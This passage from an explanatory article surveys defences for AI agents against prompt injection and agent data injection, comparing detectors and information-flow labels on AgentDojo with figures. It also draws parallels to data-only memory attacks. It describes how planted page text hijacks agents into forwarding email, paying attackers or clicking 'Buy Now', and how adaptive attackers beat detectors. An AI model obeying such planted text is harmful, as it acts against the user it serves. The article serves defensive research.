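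With Gemini, AttriGuard took 32 seconds per task, about three times as long as the 11 seconds for an undefended agent. It also has more chances to make a mistake in longer runs. With Llama, the share of travel tasks completed fell by roughly 20%, which He and colleagues link to sequences of up to 18 tool calls. For example, a check that wrongly blocked 1% of steps would interrupt about 17% of 18-step runs if the errors were independent.

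### When the planted text takes over

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes both inputs. Each time a tool returns a result, AgentSentry replaces the user's request with a question asking whether any of the content is meant to direct the agent. If the model identifies such text, AgentSentry removes it and runs the agent again with the original request. If the agent no longer plans the same action, AgentSentry attributes that action to the planted text and continues from the cleaned content. It also compares up to three consecutive checks, in case the text's influence grows gradually.

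One AgentDojo case closely resembles a mid-task hijack. A user asks the agent to create a lunch appointment, but an existing calendar entry contains instructions to read the user's unread email, forward it to an outsider, delete the sent message and then return to the appointment. At the first two checks, AgentSentry detected the planted instructions, but the agent's proposed actions still served the user. At the third check, the agent proposed reading the email. It did not propose this when the planted instructions were removed, so AgentSentry blocked the action, and the agent went on to create the appointment.

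In most of the benchmark's attacks, the takeover began at or immediately after the first tool result that contained planted text. In a smaller group it began one or two turns later, and it rarely began in the final reply. For these attacks, the best time to check is just after the agent has read something and before it acts.

Most AgentDojo attacks take only a few steps. Zhang and colleagues built a harder test in which the planted text had to remain effective over longer intervals, pass through the agent's memory or be combined from several sources. AgentSentry missed 11 of 96 attacks and intervened in 9 of 96 harmless runs. It did worse when the harmful action was further from the planted text.

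On the standard benchmark, none of 949 attacks succeeded on any of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested. For each model, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs up to 0.39%. They also tested MELON and AttriGuard, with these average results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 50.4% | 0% |
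| MELON | 1.0% | 30.3% | 23.7% |
| AttriGuard | 4.2% | 72.3% | 25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 74.1% | 2.1% |

MELON's false-alarm rate is more than twice what Zhu and colleagues measured with the same model, and AttriGuard no longer stops every attack. The results evidently depend heavily on the choice of attacks and test cases, so the small gaps in the table may not be meaningful.

AgentSentry's 2.1% is two tasks out of 97, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25% to 7.25%. If hijacks were as rare as in the earlier example, most of its alarms would also be false, but each would do less harm because the agent normally continues after an alarm. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues made AgentSentry end the run at every alarm. Attacks still never succeeded, but utility under attack fell from 92.3% to 55.4%.

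The extra runs more than doubled the average time for a harmless task, from 17 to 38 seconds, and multiplied token use by about two and a half. A browser agent that reads a page after almost every click would need these checks often.

Comparing actions would also be harder because all three systems compare calls to named tools, not clicks. Zhang and colleagues tried AgentSentry on OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. AgentSentry raised alarms in 113 of 120 attacked runs and two of 60 harmless ones. Both false alarms came from web tasks.

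### A detour presented as a prerequisite

Websites often have real prerequisites. A shop may ask a customer to confirm an address before it shows a delivery date, and an agent that refused could not finish the task. An attacker can present a detour as one of these prerequisites. He et al. argue against judging actions by how plausible they look, because a planted explanation can make an unrelated action seem necessary.

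The AgentDojo attack that puts the attacker's task first is a simple version of this. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it succeeded in 33.2% of cases against undefended GPT-4o, in 3.2% with AttriGuard, and in none with MELON or AgentSentry.

MELON looks for actions that have little to do with the user's request, so a false prerequisite is harder for it to detect when it is more convincing. The agent follows the prerequisite partly because of that request, since it takes the step to finish the user's task.

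AttriGuard has a setting for this problem that rewrites a claim that a step is required as a neutral statement that, according to the page, the step is relevant. The main experiments didn't use this setting because a weaker one already stopped every attack. Stronger rewriting can also remove a genuine prerequisite. If the agent proposed confirming the address only because of the page's claim that this was necessary, AttriGuard might block the confirmation.

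The re-run can't show whether the requirement is real, because the page causes the action either way. The agent would need other evidence, such as what the shop normally asks for or an answer from the user.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Standard attacks can make a detector look much stronger than it is. He and colleagues also tested defences against an automated attacker that knew how each one worked, saw its decisions and kept revising its attack. The attacker had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases, and later up to 500. One of the defences, PromptArmor, asks a language model to remove planted instructions before the agent reads them. These are the shares of cases in which an attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash:

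| Defence | Standard attacks | Up to 200 attempts | Up to 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

None of the three defences failed until the attacker could adapt. MELON then failed in 50 of the 61 cases, while AttriGuard failed in four, or six with Llama 3.3 70B. The AttriGuard paper considers such a well-informed attacker unlikely in practice. AttriGuard's developers also ran these tests themselves, and another team might find weaknesses they missed.

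Every attack that beat AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. The agent could treat the visit as a normal way to look for more information, so it still proposed the visit after AttriGuard had weakened the page's text. This is a milder form of the prerequisite problem, since the detour only has to look useful.

Zhang and colleagues tried 36 attack variations designed around AgentSentry's methods. Of these, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those 19. In the two that succeeded, the planted text gave a false recipient as if it were an ordinary fact and contained no instruction. The test was much smaller than He and colleagues' automated search, so its results aren't comparable with AttriGuard's.

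Pinjari and Saint-Germain didn't test DriftNet against an attacker who knew about it, but its 12 misses suggest that it may be weak at detecting hijacked actions that send nothing to an outside address. In 11 of the 12, the hijacked steps were actions of this kind, such as freezing a bank card or moving an email to a folder. Changing a newsletter setting is another example. However, in nine of the 12, the step that supposedly contained the injection had no readable instruction in it, so flawed data may partly explain the misses.

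## Attacks that stay on the permitted path

The two attacks that got past AgentSentry gave the agent a false recipient but no instructions. Such an attack can work without changing the agent's planned actions. Suppose the user in the shop example also wants the agent to email the delivery date to a neighbour, whose address is in the delivery notes on the order page. The plan is to read the page, create a calendar event and send one email. If an attacker has changed the date or the address on the page, the agent can follow the plan exactly and still enter the wrong day or email a stranger.

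Control-flow integrity (CFI) has the same gap in ordinary programs, and researchers demonstrated how serious it was in 2005, the year CFI appeared.

### Programs that never leave the graph

In 2005, most defences against memory errors protected return addresses and other values that determine where a program goes next. Researchers knew that an attacker could change other values, but generally thought such data-only attacks were rare against real software. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005) tested this belief in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, using real file-transfer (FTP), SSH, Telnet and web servers with known memory errors. Each of their attacks did as much damage as a control-flow attack through the same error. On one FTP server, changing a stored user number gave an ordinary account an administrator's access to files, even though the server ran only its own code in an order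 its developers had intended.

The values that mattered included configuration settings, users' identities, input the program had already checked, and the yes-or-no results of decisions such as whether to allow a login. Finding them took careful study of each program's source code. Chen and colleagues suspected that attackers had no reason to make that effort while control-flow attacks were easier, but would make it once defences blocked them.

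Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015) asked in *Control-Flow Bending* what an attacker could still do against the best possible CFI. They assumed an ideal control-flow graph, which contains a transition only if some legitimate run uses it. Nobody knows how to build one for a real program, so real versions of CFI allow more transitions than the ideal graph would.

In control-flow bending, every transition is in the graph, but no legitimate run may follow the same sequence of transitions. The unrequested refund in the shop software was an example, because the program called the date function from one place but returned to another. A data-only attack is even harder to detect because, as Carlini and colleagues define it, its whole sequence of instructions could also occur in a legitimate run.

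They examined six programs, assuming that an attacker could change each program's memory at one moment:

| What the attacker could do | Ideal CFI alone | Ideal CFI with a shadow stack |
|---|---|---|
| Read any data in the program's memory | 6 of 6 programs | 6 of 6 |
| Run any computation inside the program | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Use all of the program's permissions | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The assumption about memory doesn't hold equally well for all six programs. Carlini and colleagues confirmed it for three. CFI stopped the known attack on a fourth, the Apache web server, before the attacker gained anything. The researchers couldn't reproduce the known attacks on the other two, but still counted both among the five programs where they concluded that powerful attacks remained possible.

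The remaining protection depended heavily on what each program did. One of them, smbclient, takes commands from a user and sends them to a file server. An attacker who controls its memory can make it send any command without leaving the graph, so CFI adds almost no protection. The web server nginx has a main process that starts other programs and child processes that handle visitors' requests. No path in the graph leads from a child process to the code that starts another program. Carlini and colleagues believe that an attacker in a child process can't reach that code if a shadow stack is in use.

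Data-only attacks can also be as flexible as return-oriented programming. In *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016), Hu, Shinde and colleagues studied attacks that change only data that doesn't directly control which code runs next. They found enough usable operations for arbitrary computation in eight of nine real programs, and confirmed that Turing-complete attacks were possible on two. They also built three complete attacks that worked despite non-executable data and randomised addresses, one of which turned a program into a bot that took commands over the network.

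The obvious response is to check values as well as transitions, as Castro, Costa and Harris proposed in *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* (2006). Their method uses a graph of how data should move through a program, which a tool derives from the code in advance. Chong judged in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025) that the field had still not adequately addressed the threat.

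### Choosing a branch with false information

An agent's plan has a similar weakness wherever it contains a choice. If the user wants the neighbour invited only when the parcel is due on a weekend, an attacker who puts a false date on the order page can control whether the invitation goes out. The computer-use plans that Foerster and colleagues studied contain many such choices, and the agent makes most of them based on what a vision model reports about the screen.

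They showed that this kind of attack, branch steering, works against their own system. In one test, the agent was looking for the natural products section of drugs.com, but the vision model directed it to the page for a particular drug and gave a plausible reason for the choice.

Foerster and colleagues then tried two checks on the vision model's answers. In one, a separate model compared the answer with the page's underlying code. In the other, a model from a different developer compared the answer with the screenshot, on the theory that an attack tuned to one model will often fail on another. If a check found a mismatch, the run stopped and the user received a record of it.

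Neither check reliably stopped the attacks. The comparison with the page's code blocked one version of an attack and missed another. The second model had trouble telling false page elements from real ones. Even when Foerster and colleagues made this check so strict that it raised many false alarms, one attack got past both.

In a test on ten attacked runs and 17 harmless tasks, checking models told to look for a narrow type of attack kept false alarms under control but missed other types. Broader instructions covered more attacks but interrupted more harmless tasks. The second-model check also raised the system's token use to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent.

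These tests are small and assume the attacker knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. Few attackers on the open web would know that much about a particular user, but they could guess the routine steps that many plans share.

### Mistaking page text for trusted data

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), whose title echoes that of the 2005 paper, reports a related problem in commercial products. An agent's context mixes text that anyone could have written with facts supplied by the application, such as who sent a message or which button is which. In agent data injection, the model mistakes an attacker's text for one of these facts and keeps working on the user's task, but with false information.

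Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Nanobrowser, Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, all of which browse the web. An agent asked only to summarise product reviews could end up clicking "Buy Now". The attack also worked on the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which ran an attacker's commands or accepted malicious code without reviewing it. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers.

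OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Nanobrowser had not replied by the time of the paper.

Asking the user for approval didn't help much. The Chrome extension showed an approval prompt before it clicked, but the prompt didn't specify what it would click. The coding agents explained their actions, but their explanations relied on the same false information, so even a careful user could easily have approved them.

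To compare defences, Choi and colleagues added 108 of these attacks to the AgentDojo benchmark and ran them against an agent that used GPT-5.2. Ordinary planted instructions hardly ever worked on this agent, even without an added defence, and succeeded in only 0.2% of 935 attempts. Agent data injection was far more successful:

| Defence | Success rate of agent data injection |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
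| Filter for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| Model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan-then-execute (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Random codes added to the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| CaMeL's fixed plan, without its rules about data | 25.0% |
| Written policies for each tool (Progent) | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict rules about data | 0% |

The model that compared actions with the request allowed 94 of the 108 attacks. It flagged the other 14 for human review, but identified the false data as the reason in only one case. Its poor performance is unsurprising, because the agent's actions fit the request.

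Only the strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed only 36.5% of users' tasks when there were no attacks, compared with 86.5% when it had no defence. Random codes and Progent kept task completion without attacks above 80% but let through more than a fifth of the attacks.

### Labels for where a value came from

CaMeL's strict rules are a form of information-flow control, an established computer security method that labels each piece of data and restricts where it may go. To prevent the wrong email in the shop example, the system would label the address "untrusted" because it came from the page, and forbid untrusted values in the recipient field.

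*SPA*, by Girrens and Wang (2026), combines such labels with a fixed plan. In its main example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, then on Tuesday asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The right plan is to retrieve the invoice and pay it. If the account number on the invoice is an attacker's, the agent will pay the attacker while following that plan.

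SPA's labels track both how secret a value is and how far the system trusts it. For trust alone, suppose that I(x) is 1 if x is trusted and 0 if it is untrusted. A step that uses the values x₁, …, xₙ then has the trust level

I(step) = min(I(b), I(x₁), …, I(xₙ))

where b is the condition that determines whether the step runs, if there is one. SPA permits an action only if I(step) is at least the level that action requires.

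In the shop example, suppose sending an email requires level 1. The neighbour's address comes from the order page, so its level is 0, and the email fails the check. One untrusted value is enough to make an action fail, even if all the others are trusted.

The term I(b) deals with branch steering. If the user typed the neighbour's address but the date on the page determines whether the invitation goes out, the address has level 1 and the condition has level 0, so the rule blocks this invitation as well. The rule is deterministic and replaces the checking models that Foerster and colleagues' attacks deceived, but it blocks the invitation even when the date is correct.

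Processing a value can't make it more trusted. A summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted, so an attacker gains nothing by having the quarantined model rewrite the text. SPA gives a value the highest secrecy level among its sources, as AgentArmor does.

AgentArmor uses a language model to infer which text influenced which action. In SPA, the plan contains these connections, written in a small language designed for easy checking, so ordinary code can check the whole plan before any action runs. If the check finds a violation, SPA rejects the plan and doesn't let the planner try again, since repeated attempts could eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes.

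SPA also stores the labels with anything the agent saves, so an untrusted account number saved on Monday is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday. This addresses the problem Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in agents that kept notes without recording where the notes came from. The planner receives only a description of each stored item, such as "details of the Acme invoice", never its contents.

### What strict labels cost

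Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with the small model GPT-5.4-nano. They also divided the benchmark's 97 user tasks into sequences of linked requests, to test whether the agent could safely reuse stored results:

| Test | Labels | User tasks completed without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Linked requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
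| Linked requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

With the labels on, the agent failed almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete, and the attack success rate fell by less than half a percentage point. These tests understate the labels' benefit because their attacks mainly planted instructions, which a fixed plan already stops, and so seldom tested the protection that labels add. Choi and colleagues' attacks targeted values, and CaMeL's strict rules reduced those attacks' success rate from 25.0% to zero.

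With labels on, though, about 53% of runs on single requests stopped at the check, usually because the plan passed a tool's output to an action that required trusted input. Many ordinary tasks have to do this. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent needs the account number on it. The rule treats genuine and altered invoices the same way because both come from outside.

Girrens and Wang suggest several ways to recover some of these tasks, including labels for individual fields and checks that can raise a value's trust level. For example, a payment system might trust an account number on a new invoice if the user has already paid the same supplier at that account. Someone would have to write such a check for each kind of value, and a mistake in a check would let an attacker's value through.

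Labels are also hard to track through a language model. In an ordinary program, analysis software can follow a value from one memory location to another. *Ghost in the Agent*, by Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), points out that a model may paraphrase untrusted text until none of the original words remain. The text may also change which tool the model chooses without appearing in the tool's input. It is safest to assume that everything the model produces after reading untrusted text is also untrusted, but strict systems block so much because they make this assumption.

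Missing even one connection can undo the protection. Choi and colleagues found that CaMeL's normal mode lost its labels when the quarantined model extracted values from a tool's output, and they reported this to CaMeL's developers as a bug. In that mode, 23.1% of their attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than with no rules about data.

Cai and colleagues propose NeuroTaint, a tool that reconstructs these connections from the log after a run has finished. It compares meanings as well as words, and tests whether an action would still have happened without the suspicious text. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it scored an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for Fides, Microsoft's planner that chooses one step at a time. Because NeuroTaint runs afterward, it could help a user discover that an email went to the wrong person but couldn't prevent the email from being sent.

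### Counting approvals as well as failures

Microsoft researchers argue that studies of information-flow control usually make it look too costly. An agent with strict labels fails a task when it needs a forbidden action, while an unprotected agent in the same study can do anything it likes. Real products often ask the user before consequential actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore count how many approvals an agent needs. If task i needs vᵢ approvals, their measure is

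TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / (number of tasks)

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without any approval.

An agent that had to ask before every consequential action scored 24.3% on AgentDojo by this measure, using OpenAI's o3-mini. Labels alone raised the score to 35.5%, because the agent could skip asking when they showed an action was safe. Fides, which also hides untrusted text from the planner, reached 50.1%.

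Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, scored 59.1%. It builds on Fides but gives the planner the labels and rules, so the planner can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text, which then counts as trusted. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse it once instead of giving ten separate approvals.

With a newer model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for Fides. When approvals were unlimited, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than Fides (73.2% vs. 75.7%).

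These figures assume that users always make the right decision. Fewer questions may well make users more careful about each one, but a mistaken endorsement does more harm than a mistaken approval. A user who endorsed a to-do list without noticing an attacker's item in it would authorise that item too. The misleading approval messages that Choi and colleagues saw would make such mistakes more likely, and Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of better messages to future work.

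### Why clicks are hard to label

Unlike `send_email`, `click(x, y)` has no recipient field for a rule to check. In Foerster and colleagues' system, a vision model finds the coordinates on a screen that may contain an attacker's content, so a strict rule would treat them all as untrusted. Forbidding untrusted coordinates would block practically every click, but allowing them would let the agent click a fake button.

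Typing poses a similar problem because the same text can be harmless in a search box and dangerous in the recipient field of an email, and the typing command doesn't identify which box is active. The harm may not happen until several actions later, when the agent clicks "Send". Enforcing a rule about recipients would require connecting these actions and recognising that together they send an email.

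Kolluri and colleagues show that labels can still work in a browser when the site and tasks are simple enough. They tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark with simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Software marked posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and replaced their text with variable names. It treated buttons, text boxes and other parts supplied by the site as trusted. The agent could scroll freely, but once it had read any of the hidden text, it needed approval to click, type or navigate.

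Attacks diverted the basic agent from its task in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. None diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals and usually completed more of the users' tasks. With o4-mini on Reddit, for example, it raised the completion rate from 36.1% to 63.9%, probably because the planted text no longer distracted the agent.

In every case, the user's task was either to post a comment or to upvote a post, and neither requires reading what other people have written. An agent that had to choose a post based on its content would have to reveal the hidden text and then ask for an endorsement or for approval of its later clicks. The researchers could also decide in advance which parts of the two sites were trustworthy. An unfamiliar shop's order page may not make clear whether the shop or a third-party seller wrote the delivery notes.

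One way around the problem for browser agents is to apply rules to the requests the browser sends to a website. Foerster and colleagues mention CeLLMate, a system that does this. A request to send a message usually contains the recipient and the text together, even if the agent needed a dozen clicks to prepare it. Someone still has to work out what each site's requests mean. This approach is harder to apply to desktop programs, because they have no equivalent point where a rule could intercept every action.

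### What the attacker still can't do

A fixed plan limits these attacks even without rules about data. Planted text can't add an action, so the attacker can only use the actions already in the plan. In the shop example, the attacker can falsify the date and possibly redirect the email, but can't change the newsletter setting or buy anything. If the user typed the neighbour's address in the original request, the attacker can't redirect the email either.

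Carlini and colleagues found the same kind of limit in nginx, where no permitted path led from a child process to the code that starts other programs. They concluded that CFI with a shadow stack still makes attacks harder, because attackers can only make requests that the program can already make and must adapt the attack to each program.

Their smbclient result shows the risk of plans with very general steps, such as running code supplied by a web page. An attacker can do less with clicks at coordinates chosen from the page, but still more than with named operations. Foerster and colleagues argue that attacks become harder as the attacker has to deceive the vision model more times and match a more specific plan. Misleading the agent at one routine step is therefore easier than steering it through a bank transfer the user requested.

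The user can also inspect a written plan before the agent starts. In the shop example, the plan would show that the agent intends to send one email and take the address from the order page. The user could then type in the address instead.
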